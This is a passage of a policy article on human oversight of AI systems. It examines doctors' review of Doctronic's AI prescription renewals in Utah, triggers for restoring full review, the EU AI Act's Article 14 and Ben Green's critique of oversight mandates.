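The doctors were clearly reading the cases, since they withheld approval far more often than someone clicking through them would. How often the AI was wrong is less clear. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had not agreed with the AI, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had also checked some of the approved renewals, they might have found errors that the first missed. With a 95% pass mark like Nolla's, Doctronic would fail on the first doctor's opinions alone but pass once the second doctor's were included. It would fail Legion's 98% pass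 mark either way.

The results are also worse than those the company cited in its application. In that study of 500 online urgent-care visits, co-written by a Doctronic founder, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, so the earlier figure was never a good prediction of these results.

State officials are fairly positive about the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risks. Three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so the record doesn't show how the AI would do alone. Doctronic's own doctors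 also supplied the data, and the state has begun an independent evaluation.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom it turned away unnecessarily, but the tuned version might also approve more renewals that it shouldn't. The first 250 cases would then be evidence about an older version, so the company ought to repeat at least part of the first phase.

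### What should bring back closer review

In pilots like Nolla's, which start new treatments, the company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then automatically loses permission to prescribe alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every case, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Doctronic's agreement leaves more to the state's discretion. The state can change the safety plan in writing or end the agreement at any time, and the company must report every month. If the company fails to meet its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses. But the agreement sets no error rate at which doctors would have to go back to approving every renewal.

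An automatic return after severe harm is useful, but it comes too late for the patient who was harmed. Acne creams rarely cause severe harm even when they are the wrong choice, so the AI could become much less accurate at prescribing them without ever triggering a return.

A fall in agreement would be an earlier warning. Suppose doctors sample 50 prescriptions a month and return to full review whenever agreement is below 95%, which means three or more disagreements. If true agreement fell to 90%, this rule would detect the fall in about 89% of months. If it stayed at 97%, the rule would still trigger a return to full review in about one month in five. The company could reduce these false alarms by having doctors check another 50 cases first.

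A single missed hard stop should also bring back full review, because the rule behind it is supposed to be absolute. New software or a new drug on the list should too, at least for the prescriptions it affects. Restoring review will work only if enough doctors are available to approve every prescription. A company that has grown from 100 patients to 10,000 may not have them, and would have to stop issuing prescriptions until it did.

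### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act has no stages after which oversight can lapse. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or forms part of certain medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

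- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The list covers most of what a supervisor needs, though it doesn't mention having enough time. It also doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, so watching the system with a stop button may be enough. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

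Article 14 sets no numerical standard for overseers' performance. It doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, how quickly they must respond or how many systems one person may oversee. Other articles require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance and to state their accuracy, but these requirements don't cover the person overseeing the system. This flexibility is reasonable because no single catch rate would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. But a regulator could require each provider to measure the catch rate without setting the same minimum for everyone.

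The requirement about automation bias is particularly weak. A warning to check the computer aid did not protect many of the students in the life-support experiment, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias can still be subject to it.

Nobody knows how well Article 14 will work, because it does not apply yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

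### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green found that people generally couldn't perform the oversight functions that 41 government policies gave them. He argues that such policies can also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and governments then adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would require government agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the evidence.

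In April 2026, Utah officials defended the Doctronic pilot with an argument like the one Green warns about. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board had asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the request in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was reviewing every refill, which they said ensured that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

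A doctor's review makes a renewal safer, but the officials treated the existence of the review as proof that it worked, without knowing what share of bad renewals the doctors caught. Utah is doing part of what Green recommends, though, by testing the AI on a small number of patients and publishing the agreements before deciding whether to change the law.

The AI Act addresses Green's point about blame by placing duties on the provider and the deployer, not only the overseer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An employer therefore can't comply by putting an untrained employee in front of a screen. A system that nobody could oversee effectively would fail Article 14, and the provider could not lawfully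 sell it for a high-risk use.

This is a weaker answer to Green's worry that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider itself assesses whether the oversight is effective before putting the system on the market. Authorities can investigate later and order changes or a withdrawal. But without a measured catch rate, they may have little to examine beyond the design of the controls and the overseers' training records.
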